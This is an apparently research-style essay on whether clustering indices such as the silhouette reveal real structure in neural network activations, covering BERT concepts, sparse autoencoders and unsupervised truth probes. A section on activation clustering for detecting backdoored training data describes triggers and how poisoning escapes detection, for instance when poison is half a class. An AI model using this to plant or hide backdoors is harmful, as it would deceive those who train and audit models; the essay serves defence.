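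Yang and colleagues also tested the choice of layer without using silhouettes. They trained a small network to recognise harmful requests from the activations of one layer, then trained the main model to use its output. At the bottleneck of Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the average share of harmful requests that succeeded from 24.7 to 2.8 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent at the last layer. They also tried other layers near the input and the output, and the results got worse towards both ends. This is good evidence for choosing a middle layer, but it doesn't show that layer 14 is better than layer 12 or 17, a level of precision that the silhouettes seem to provide.

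In speech models, the silhouette can be a poor guide to the quality of the groups. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper* (2025) ran k-means on each layer and compared the clusters with known labels. In Whisper, agreement with the labels rose up to layer 7 while the silhouette stayed flat. After further training, Whisper's silhouettes were slightly higher, but its agreement with the labels was lower. Each layer had its own partition and its own space, so a change in the silhouette could come from either.

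Keeping the partition the same removes one of these causes. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) uses a fixed set of labels, the speech sounds of Dutch, and reduces every layer to 36 dimensions before computing the silhouette on speakers not used to fit the reduction. This makes the layers easier to compare, although 36 dimensions can still hold more noise in one layer than in another. The paper reduces the layers once with principal component analysis and once with linear discriminant analysis. Linear discriminant analysis finds the directions that best separate the labelled sounds, so its silhouette measures how well a linear transformation can separate them, which may be much better than they are separated in the layer itself.

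A simpler measure would let Yang and colleagues compare layers more reliably. They could count how often a request's nearest neighbour is a translation of it rather than another request in the same language. This count depends only on the order of the distances, so multiplying all of them by the same factor does not change it. Adding the same amount to every squared distance also leaves it unchanged, though this would lower the silhouette. But translations can be each other's nearest neighbours even when the activations are spread continuously, with no gaps, so a high count would not show that the requests form separate groups.

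## Do a network's activations form separate groups?

The silhouette and most other internal indices give high scores to compact, well-separated groups. They are suitable for judging a network's categories only if the network stores those categories as separate groups of activations. If it stores them another way, a low score may describe the activations correctly without being evidence against the categories, and a high score may be unrelated to them.

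### A thousand clusters in BERT

The most direct way to look for groups is to cluster the activations. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, using a language model Google released in 2018. They ran news sentences through BERT and kept about 210,000 word occurrences, leaving out function words such as "the" and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. Each occurrence has its own activations, so the same word can fall into different clusters depending on the sentence.

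They used hierarchical clustering with Ward's criterion, which at each step merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the within-group sum of squares, and stopped at 1,000 clusters. They had tried the silhouette and the elbow method, which looks for the $k$ beyond which the within-group sum stops falling steeply, but these "did not show reliable results", according to a footnote. So they set $k$ by hand, trying to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 word occurrences or many with fewer than five different words.

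Three annotators then judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, with the sentences the words came from, and called it meaningful if the words were similar in meaning, grammar or spelling. They called 243 clusters (87.1 per cent) meaningful. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and another contained those used for sums of money. Others contained sea animals, places in Germany, or adjectives ending in "-est".

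For 187 clusters, the annotators also saw the sibling (the cluster next to it in the hierarchy) and said whether the two would form a meaningful group. They said yes for 142 (75.9 per cent). For example, percentages and sums of money were sibling clusters that together form a cluster of decimal numbers.

If the sample is typical, about 670 of the 1,000 clusters form 335 sibling pairs, and about 254 of those pairs could be merged. The resulting partition into roughly 750 clusters would be about as meaningful as the original. This is evidence against 1,000 being the one correct number of clusters, because merging two correct clusters should usually spoil both. The range of acceptable numbers may be much wider, since the annotators did not judge whether clusters could be split or whether merged pairs could be merged again.

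A merger can make sense because the categories are nested, as percentages are within decimal numbers, or because the algorithm cut a single category in two. Both seem to have happened. In the dataset that Dalvi and colleagues published, four separate clusters have exactly the same label, adverbs ending in "-ly", which suggests arbitrary cuts. The figure of 75.9 per cent counts both kinds of merger. Where the categories are nested, no single $k$ is correct, because a study of how BERT handles money needs smaller clusters than a study of how it handles numbers.

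How closely the clusters matched grammatical labels also depended on how detailed the labels were. In about 30 per cent of the clusters, at least nine words in ten had the same part-of-speech tag. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine broad classes, the share of clusters that met this threshold rose to 50 per cent, although the clusters had not changed.

### Why nested groups have no best k

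A regular hierarchy shows what happens to the silhouette. Suppose every group consists of two halves, every half of two quarters, and so on, and the distance between the two parts halves at each level down. Take any group, and call the distance between its halves 1. Half of a point's fellow members are at distance 1, a quarter at distance 1/2, an eighth at distance 1/4, and so on, which gives

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{32} + \dots = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

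The nearest other group is at distance $b = 2$, so the silhouette is $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.67$. The calculation is the same at every level, so the silhouette is 0.67 for 2 groups, for 1,000, and for any number in between that follows the hierarchy. In real data, small irregularities would determine which $k$ scored highest.

The elbow method also fails. Each time $k$ doubles, the within-group sum of squares falls to a quarter of its previous value, as it does for points spread evenly along a line. The curve therefore has no distinct bend, and the method can't distinguish a hierarchy from data with no groups.

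This could be why neither method worked on BERT. Other possible reasons are that distances in BERT's 768 dimensions cause problems and that the clusters were not round. When Dalvi and colleagues assigned new words to the cluster with the nearest centroid, the results were inaccurate, which they attributed to "non-spherical and irregularly shaped clusters". A trained classifier did better, with a precision of 75 per cent. An index that measures distance to a centroid would have the same trouble with clusters of these shapes.

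### Annotation without control groups

The 87.1 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, and Dalvi and colleagues describe no control groups. The annotators did not judge random sets of words, clusters from an untrained network, or pairs other than siblings.

The annotators would probably have rejected random sets of words, so those sets would have been an easy control. Clusters from an untrained BERT would have been a harder one, since the annotators could accept words that share only a prefix or a capital letter. Heap and colleagues found similarly shallow features in random networks.

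The question about mergers needed a control even more. In *ConceptX*, which describes the annotation platform, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) say they often expect neighbouring clusters to be similar enough to join, such as a cluster of Hindu names and a cluster of Muslim names, because the clustering is hierarchical. The algorithm places similar groups next to each other, so a high merger rate for siblings is no surprise. Many of the clusters contain names of some kind, so two clusters from distant parts of the hierarchy might also have passed as "names". Only the difference in merger rate between siblings and other pairs would show how much of the hierarchy comes from BERT.

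The raw percentage also overstates the agreement between annotators. On the first question, their answers matched the final decision 91.7 per cent of the time, but two people who each said yes to a random 87 per cent of clusters would agree about 78 per cent of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. Even that overstates the agreement, because it compares each annotator with a final decision that the annotators' own answers helped determine.

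### How recent studies choose k

Researchers still disregard the indices when they don't like the result, sometimes for good reasons. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a missing amino acid when a protein contains the same segment twice. They used k-means to cluster the models' attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the sequence to another. They described each head by nine measurements, such as how strongly it connects matching positions in the two segments.

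The silhouette was highest at three clusters for ESM-3 and at two for ESM-C, where three scored nearly as high. Pomerants and colleagues chose three for both. The within-group sum had an elbow at three in both models. With two clusters, k-means tended to merge heads that attend to positions a fixed distance away with heads that attend more to particular amino acids.

This choice is reasonable for explaining what the heads do, but it makes finding three clusters less of a discovery. Pomerants and colleagues had already seen three kinds of head by eye and had designed measurements to capture them. They then tested the clusters for significance on the same measurements that had produced them, so a positive result was almost certain. The sizes of the differences are more persuasive. In ESM-3, the seven heads in the smallest cluster scored an average of 0.65 for connecting and copying between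 the two segments, while the other two clusters averaged 0.03 and 0.05.

*AlgoTrace* (2025) clusters the activations of two versions of the language model Phi-4 as they work on tasks such as planning a short route, and treats the clusters as candidate steps of reasoning. It uses 50 clusters. To check this choice, the paper measures how much the answers differ in the clusters they pass through, and repeats the measurement with other values of $k$. The patterns of difference for 50 and 100 clusters had a correlation above 0.98, and the pattern for 30 was also similar. This shows that the comparison between answers hardly depends on $k$ once there are enough clusters, but not that 50 is the right number.

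Other studies compare the silhouette with a weak baseline. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) ran k-means on the mathematical reasoning of several language models, in 40 combinations of model and problem source. The silhouettes ranged from 0.12 to 0.32, with a mean of 0.20, and each was higher than that of any of 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes. The paper correctly notes that this rules out only random assignment. Almost any k-means result would pass this test, even on data without clusters. A better test would compare the silhouettes with those from k-means on simulated data that forms a single cloud with the same overall spread.

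Sometimes the best description has no $k$ in it. A 2025 paper had described many language models' metaphors about time as forming two clusters. In a reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that every clustering method it tried chose more than two. The reanalysis also avoided distances altogether, by having a language model read 750 new answers and name the thing that each compared time to. One comparison dominated, followed by a long tail of rare ones. The paper summarises the variety as an effective number, the exponential of the entropy, which came to 6.23. The answers were thus about as varied as if six comparisons had been equally common, although they didn't form six groups. (These clusters come from embeddings of the models' outputs, not from their activations.)

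### A judge that can tell clusters apart

A language model can replace the annotators and judge far more clusters. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this with the activity of single neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A neuron in Gemma 3 4B, for example, is active on "red", "transparent" and "display".

For each of 50 neurons in that model, Shabalin and Piotrowski collected up to 4,096 passages that activated it strongly and divided them into clusters. One method was k-means with 16 clusters. The others used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input rather than reconstruct their own input. They gave the judge, a Claude model, ten passages from each of two clusters and had it predict which cluster another passage came from.

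The judge was right 93 per cent of the time for k-means and between 92 and 94 per cent for four transcoders trained by Shabalin and Piotrowski, who designed two of them to split neurons into clusters or match small sets of neurons. For two publicly available transcoders, it was right 87 and 79 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

So the clusters are easy to tell apart, but the same could be true of clusters with no gaps between them. Suppose the 16 clusters were neighbouring stretches of a continuous range. Only 15 of the 120 pairs would be next to each other. A judge who guessed on those 15 and got all the others right would score 94 per cent, about the same as the best results here. The comparison does not include an arbitrary division of this kind. A test using only neighbouring clusters, with passages from near the boundary, would be much harder and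 more informative.

In a second test, the judge saw passages that activated the four neurons most closely linked to each cluster, instead of passages from the cluster itself. The methods' scores varied more in this test, from 60 to 76 per cent. K-means scored highest, which surprised Shabalin and Piotrowski because it ignores small combinations of neurons. Its lead over their ordinary transcoder, which scored 73 per cent, is within the margin of error.

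### Four pictures of how concepts are stored

Whether a flat or low score is bad news depends on how the network stores its concepts. It could store them as separate groups, as a hierarchy, as positions along a continuous shape, or as directions that add up. The next table gives the silhouette for an idealised example of each:

- *Separate groups:* sixteen clouds, with a distance of 1 between any two points in the same cloud and 10 between points in different clouds.
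- *Hierarchy:* the regular hierarchy described above.
- *Continuous shape:* points spread evenly along a line.
- *Overlapping directions:* each activation is the sum of about 80 features out of a very large number, all equally strong and at right angles. The groups depend on which of one, two, four or six chosen features are active.

| Picture | 2 groups | 4 groups | 16 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
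| Separate groups | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.90 | about 0 |
| Hierarchy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Continuous shape | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Overlapping directions | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

An internal validity index has a clear peak only when the data form separate groups. If a network stores concepts as separate groups, a high value at one $k$ and low values elsewhere are good evidence that the clustering has found them. Low values at every $k$ would mean that there are no such groups, or that noise in many dimensions has hidden them.

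In a hierarchy, a high score shows that the groups at that level are real, but not that the level is special. On a continuous shape, scores above 0.5 come from dividing the data into groups, and nothing in the data marks the boundaries. The scores in the two rows are too similar to distinguish the cases, particularly once noise lowers both. One would have to look at the boundaries, which run through empty gaps in a hierarchy and through crowded regions on a line.

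The last row matters most for SAEs because it corresponds to the superposition hypothesis. Two activations that agree on the chosen features still differ on about 160 others, so they are $\sqrt{160}$ apart. If they also differ on one chosen feature, they are $\sqrt{161}$ apart, and the silhouette is $1-\sqrt{160/161} = 0.003$. The score is almost zero even though the categories are clear-cut, with each feature either fully present or fully absent. A high score would mean that one feature was strong enough to outweigh all the others, not that it was more real.

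### Concepts that overlap

Real activations are less tidy than that. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, measured how well single concepts stand out, using images and texts in which people had marked where each concept occurs. For every concept they found a direction in the activations and scored each token by its dot product with that direction. (An image model's tokens are patches of the picture.)

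The scores of tokens inside and outside a concept overlapped heavily. On one image collection, Goldberg and colleagues set a threshold that only 2 per cent of outside tokens exceeded. Even in the best layers, only about 40 per cent of inside tokens exceeded it, on average. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, their centres would be 1.8 standard deviations apart. Two such curves, mixed in equal numbers, form a single hump, because a second appears only when the centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart. A clustering algorithm would therefore find no gap along this direction.

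Yet the concept was easy to detect in a whole image, because most images that contained it had at least one token above the threshold. On a collection of everyday photographs, judging each image by its highest-scoring token gave an F1 score of 0.83, while averaging over all tokens gave 0.67. (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.) Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only 5 to 10 per cent of inside tokens exceeded.

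Goldberg and colleagues trace this long upper tail to attention heads that both read and write the concept's direction. In a simplified model, they prove that such a head multiplies existing differences in score, and multiplies those among high scores fastest when the scores already lean towards the high end.

Under this picture, a model that recognises cars well should have a low silhouette for "car tokens" against all other tokens. Some of the overlap may come from the labels, since a patch from the middle of a car door counts as "car" even if it could be part of a fridge. A researcher who kept only the tail of highest-scoring car tokens and compared them with tokens from other images would get a misleadingly high silhouette, because the selection had removed everything in between.

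Concepts can also cut across one another, as meaning and language do in the requests that Yang and colleagues studied. A sum of directions can represent both at once, but a single tree has to put one above the other.

### Hierarchies of features and absorption

SAE features can form hierarchies too, with a general feature such as "tennis" above specific ones such as "tennis racket". A racket should then activate both. Training for sparsity works against this, as a small example shows. Suppose the direction for tennis is $(1,0)$ and the direction for whatever is peculiar to rackets is $(0,1)$. A picture of a racket has the activation $(1,1)$. Two dictionaries rebuild it perfectly:

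- With the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the SAE needs both, each with weight 1.
- With the features $(1,0)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$, it needs only the second, with weight 1.41.

The second dictionary uses fewer features and a smaller total weight, so training favours it. Its "tennis" feature is active on tennis scenes without a racket and inactive when a racket appears. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed the general one. Both dictionaries have the same explained variance, but a search using the second one's "tennis" feature would miss every tennis scene with a racket. A search for deception could fail in the same way if a more specific feature had absorbed the general one.

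Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for hierarchies in SAEs trained on the activations of three image models. For most SAE designs, they placed feature A above feature B if A was usually active whenever B was. They then checked whether lower features were more specific, whether features under the same parent resembled each other, and whether parents and children were active together with matching strength. The table shows how deep the hierarchies were for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

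| SAE design | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Two levels built in | 6,137 | 0 |

Most designs produced little more than two levels, but the image models' hierarchies may be deeper, because absorption can hide levels. If a child feature completely suppresses its parent, the two are never active together, so the method doesn't link them. Grandien and colleagues found similar trends for all three image models and conclude that the limits come mainly from SAE training.

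They also found a milder form, soft absorption, in which parent and child are both active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. This happened even in designs that reduced complete absorption.

Scores for these hierarchies need the same caution as scores for clusters. A link exists only if the parent is usually active when the child is, so the definition of a link partly guarantees a high score for joint activity. The design with two fixed levels scored well on joint activity for a similar reason, but its children were seldom more specific than their parents, so the hierarchy meant little. A hierarchy can also score well without matching what a person would expect. One feature for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables below it, probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for all three.

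### Concepts as curved shapes

Some concepts have no natural boundaries. Temperatures, ages and years vary continuously, and a network may store them that way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, replace the sum of directions in the superposition hypothesis with a sum of positions on shapes:

$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(m_i),$$

where $m_i$ is a position on the $i$-th shape (a manifold, in mathematical terms), $f_i$ places that shape in the space of activations, and only a few shapes contribute at a time. If every shape is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the superposition hypothesis.

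Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed only in a temperature, a colour, a day or a year. The activations, plotted along their main directions of variation, lay on smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values next to each other. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" also changed the model's output gradually, so the later layers respond to positions in between.

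An index can be misleading for the days of the week. Their activations could form seven tight clusters on a ring and get a high silhouette. But the gaps between clusters would reflect the sentences, which never mention a day between Wednesday and Thursday, and wouldn't show that the network treats the days as seven separate categories. For years or temperatures, the score would depend on which values the researcher included.

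An SAE can represent a ring in different ways. Four features pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. Two features would not be enough, because an SAE cannot give a feature a negative weight. The SAE can also use 24 features that each cover a short arc, with only one active at a time, which explains 99.4% of the variance. A strict limit on how many features can be active at once favours the arcs.

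In artificial data with 48 known shapes, the SAEs came closest to using one small set of features per shape when they had about four active features. With fewer, they broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, they spread each shape over many redundant features. Bhalla and colleagues call the last outcome dilution and report that SAEs on Llama mostly show it. Rebuilding a shape took far more features than it has dimensions. In the case of calendar years, some features were active for years with the same last digit, and others for years in the same decade. All the SAEs in this analysis explained more than 85% of the variance, so good reconstruction did not prevent the fragmentation.

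Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why SAEs with different seeds learn different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide a shape. The ring example supports this only in part. Turning the four features by 45 degrees gives an equally good set, and each new feature has a similarity of 0.71 to its nearest old one, just above the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match. But turning the 24 features by half an arc leaves each one with a similarity above 0.99 to its nearest old feature. Finer divisions should therefore match better from run to run, but Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries matched worse. The explanation could still hold if larger dictionaries mostly cover additional shapes instead of dividing the same ones more finely.

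Some features may also differ between runs because training never moved them far from their random starting directions. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder with 32,000 features, about three quarters of the features that reappeared with a new seed were close copies of single neurons. In a larger transcoder, the typical feature that did not copy a neuron still had a similarity of 0.48 to its starting direction.

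If features are fragments of larger shapes, researchers need to find which ones belong together. They could cluster the features by the similarity of their directions, then score the result with an internal index. Bhalla and colleagues tried clustering nine features this way, three each for colours, days and temperatures, and the similarities did not reveal the three sets. Features on opposite sides of a ring point in opposite directions, and features that jointly span a shape may be at right angles. Measures of which features tend to be active together, or to exclude one another, recovered the sets much better. The test was small, but the geometry suggests that the problem is general. An index may give a high score to a compact, well-separated cluster of near-copies of one fragment, and a low score to the features that make up a whole concept.

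## Are the groups that were found the ones that matter?

A group can be compact, well separated and present in every run without being the one a researcher wanted. Someone who clusters film reviews to separate praise from criticism may get long reviews and short ones instead. Mistaking one split for the other causes harm when people act on the result. Researchers have divided activations into two groups without labels, both to find tampered training data and to find out which statements a language model represents as true. In both cases they need to know what the two groups represent as well as that they exist.

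### Splitting a class to find poisoned data

Anyone who trains a network on data from strangers risks a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network misclassify inputs carrying a certain mark. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier whose training data include pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled "speed limit". The network classifies any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit sign but otherwise works normally, so ordinary tests miss the problem.

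Chen and colleagues reasoned that such a network arrives at "speed limit" by two routes, one for real speed limit signs and one for stop signs with a sticker, and that its activations should show the difference. Their method, activation clustering, works like this:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run the training examples through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
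3. Separate the examples by class.
4. Reduce each class's activations to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another.
5. Run k-means with $k=2$ on each class.
6. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poisoned.

The first five steps worked well. With 10 per cent of the handwritten-digit data poisoned, k-means on the activations correctly sorted 99.97 per cent of the examples into poisoned and clean, while clustering the raw pixels got 58.6 per cent right. Activation clustering made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews.

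The sixth step is harder, because k-means also splits a clean class in two. One rule compares the sizes of the two clusters, since poisoned examples are normally a minority, while clean classes tended to split more evenly. Another uses the silhouette, on the assumption that two clusters fit a poisoned class better than a clean one. The table shows both measures for poisoned and clean versions of six of the ten classes that Chen and colleagues examined.

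| Class | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 15% | 42% |
| Digit 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 15% | 43% |
| Digit 4 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 15% | 30% |
| Speed limit signs | 0.13 | 0.11 | 15% | 37% |
| Warning signs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 29% | 45% |
| Negative reviews | 0.30 | 0.07 | 9% | 44% |

On Kaufman and Rousseeuw's silhouette scale, eight of the ten poisoned classes have no substantial structure, even though k-means had found the poison almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues suggest a silhouette threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.12 would flag eight of the ten poisoned classes and no clean ones, but nobody could have chosen it without seeing both the clean and the poisoned versions. Cluster size is also ambiguous, since the clean digit 4 splits 30 to 70 and the poisoned warning signs split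 29 to 71.

A third rule, which did better, removes one cluster, trains a new network without it, and has the new network classify the removed examples. The cluster is probably harmless if most of them get their original label, and probably poison if most get some other label. Chen and colleagues divided the number that got the original label by the number that got the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for the poisoned classes and at least 3.5 for the clean ones. The rule has an advantage over the silhouette because it uses information about the other classes.

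### Harmless groups that separate too

Classes often contain natural subgroups, and k-means might find those instead of the poison. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with other digits. The method still separated the poison with 99.9 per cent accuracy. They suggest this is because the network had to learn to tell the source digits from the merged class, but not to tell 7, 8 and 9 apart.

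However, a network may retain such differences. Suppose that 15 per cent of a hospital's X-rays of healthy lungs come from a portable machine that leaves a bright edge on the picture. If the network detects the edge, these images may form a small, compact cluster that looks just like poisoned data. Retraining may not help. If doctors mostly use the portable machine for very ill patients, a network trained without the machine's images of healthy lungs may classify those images as showing illness, and the third rule will report an attack.

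A harmless subgroup can also hide real poison, because k-means with $k=2$ splits a class only once. In a hypothetical class, 55 per cent of the images are ordinary, 40 per cent come from a second camera and 5 per cent are poison. The second camera's images lie 4 units from the ordinary ones, and the poison lies 6 units from the ordinary ones in a perpendicular direction. Splitting off the second camera's images lowers the average squared error by 3.9, while splitting off the poison lowers it by only 1.8. K-means will therefore split off the second camera's images and leave the poison grouped with the ordinary ones, although the poison is further away.

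The same failure, or a similar one, occurred with recordings of spoken commands. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), activation clustering removed 24 per cent of the harmless recordings and only 4 per cent of the poisoned ones. Discarding a quarter of the data at random would have removed about six times as many poisoned recordings.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested a version that flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35 per cent of its class. On chest X-rays, it caught at least 99.5 per cent of the poisoned images and flagged no clean ones. On CIFAR-10, whose training set holds 50,000 small photographs in ten equal classes, it gave false alarms in two of five runs on clean data, flagging 1,731 and 1,499 images. Tamang does not explain these false alarms.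 The counts are about 35 and 30 per cent of a single class, so the simplest explanation is that in each run one ordinary class split unevenly enough for its smaller cluster to fall within the limit.

The size limit can also make the method miss poison. When Tamang poisoned 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, the poison made up a third of the target class and the method caught 96 per cent of it. At 10 per cent, the poison made up half of the class and the method flagged nothing, although the backdoor worked 97 per cent of the time. The 35 per cent limit works only if the poison is a clear minority of the class, and defenders can't confirm that from the activations. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) found activation clustering largely ineffective against stealthy attacks without explicit triggers, so defenders can't count on poison forming a separate cluster.

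### What verified examples add

Chen and colleagues point out that a trusted clean dataset would give a better threshold for the silhouette. In their results, the poisoned version of a class scored higher than the clean version in nine of ten cases and tied with it in the other, the warning signs. But for the digit 2 the difference was only 0.02, so even a comparison with clean data would sometimes be too close to act on.

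Examples of the poison itself are more informative. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an expert has verified a small number of training examples, some clean and some poisoned. A network trained on other images places all the examples in a space where similar ones lie close together. Each unverified example then gets the score

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}},$$

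where $s_j$ is its cosine similarity to verified example $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest examples count. With $\tau = 10$, an example with a similarity of 0.9 to one verified poison and 0.6 to one verified clean image scores 0.95. The method fits nothing to the verified examples, so it can work with very few of them.

On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in each of three attacks that need no trigger, and discarded less than 2 per cent of the data. Han and colleagues report that even a handful of verified poisons helps considerably. They explain that a verified poison shows a defender which unusual group to look for, whereas a defender who has only clean examples knows what is normal and must suspect everything else, including the portable X-rays.

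Such labels can be expensive and unreliable. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of the poisoned images whose labels looked correct. The study also found that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones could make one detector perform worse than chance.

### Looking for what a model takes to be true

Labels are even harder to get when the question is what a language model knows. A model may repeat a common error even when its activations contain the right answer, and people may not know the answers to difficult questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to find the answers in the activations without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

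It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No". It then trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and converts it into a probability that the text is true. If $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ are the probabilities for the two versions of question $i$, training minimises

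$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big( \big[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\, p_i^-\}^2 \Big).$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards it for giving one version a probability near 0.

Over ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real ones. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggests that the activations can contain a correct answer even when the model's output is wrong.

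CCS divides the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group means "yes". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used labels to make this one choice, scoring both possibilities and keeping the better one. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and".

### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the two conditions perfectly. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy them.

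Suppose $h$ is any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, with $h=1$ for yes and $h=0$ for no. Suppose also that the probe returns $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. The first term is zero because the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero because one of them is 0. A set of 1,000 questions can be divided into yes and no in $2^{1000}$ ways, and each division has a probe with a perfect score.

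Imperfect probes have the same problem. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for a question. Replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer, but the first term stays at 0.01. The second term changes only because the original formula treats 0 and 1 differently. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version in which the second term also stays the same, so reversing the answers to any set of questions leaves the corrected loss unchanged.

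The proof shows that these probes exist, not that training will find them. A real probe can only use what it can read from the activations with a weighted sum, and the number of words may not be there in that form. But this means that singling out truth depends on the activations rather than on the logic of negation. Truth has to be more prominent in the activations than anything else that differs between the two versions.

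### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when something else is more prominent by adding an irrelevant word to film reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of half the reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The model, Chinchilla, had to classify each review as positive or negative.

CCS, k-means with two clusters and the first principal component all did well on the unchanged reviews. With the extra words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance. K-means and the principal component separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many CCS runs also did so, with 100 per cent accuracy, but others that differed only in their random start did not.

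A more realistic version included a character called Alice, whose opinion was chosen at random for each review. All three methods mostly recovered Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Even this may overstate the result, because Farquhar and colleagues note that the direction might only reflect whether Alice's word and the final word of the text are the same.

The effect depended on the model and the task. A model trained to follow instructions needed several repetitions of Alice's opinion before the methods picked it up. When Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a text, k-means found the right answers despite "Banana" and "Shed", because the topic was more prominent than the extra word.

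It may seem strange that an extra word matters at all, since both versions of a question contain it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the model also represents combinations of features, such as "Yes together with Banana". Suppose three coordinates record the answer word, the truth of the text, and this combination, with strengths 1, 1 and 3. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation gives

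$$(2,\ \pm 2,\ +6)\ \text{for Banana}, \qquad (2,\ \pm 2,\ -6)\ \text{for Shed},$$

where the middle sign depends on the right answer. The average over all questions is $(2, 0, 0)$, so the usual subtraction removes only the first coordinate.

The data then form four tight groups, which can be divided perfectly by either truth or word. The silhouette is 0.84 for the division by word and 0.28 for the division by truth, so selecting the higher score would give the wrong division by a wide margin. K-means would also give the wrong one. Both divisions are real, and repeating the analysis on new questions would reproduce the wrong one every time.

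### Using clusters to remove a distraction

Laurito and colleagues use clustering to fix this problem, in a method called cluster normalisation. They average the two activations of each pair, which cancels whatever differs between "Yes" and "No", including truth, but keeps what the two versions share, including the extra word. They cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, then subtract each cluster's average "Yes" and "No" activations instead of the whole dataset's. In the example, the average difference among the "Banana" questions is $(2, 0, 6)$. Subtracting it leaves only the truth component, $(0, \pm 2, 0)$.

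They tested the method on film reviews with the model Mistral-7B. The table shows how accurately each probe classified the reviews' sentiment.

| Probe | Random word added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS, cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| First principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| First principal component, cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Trained with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

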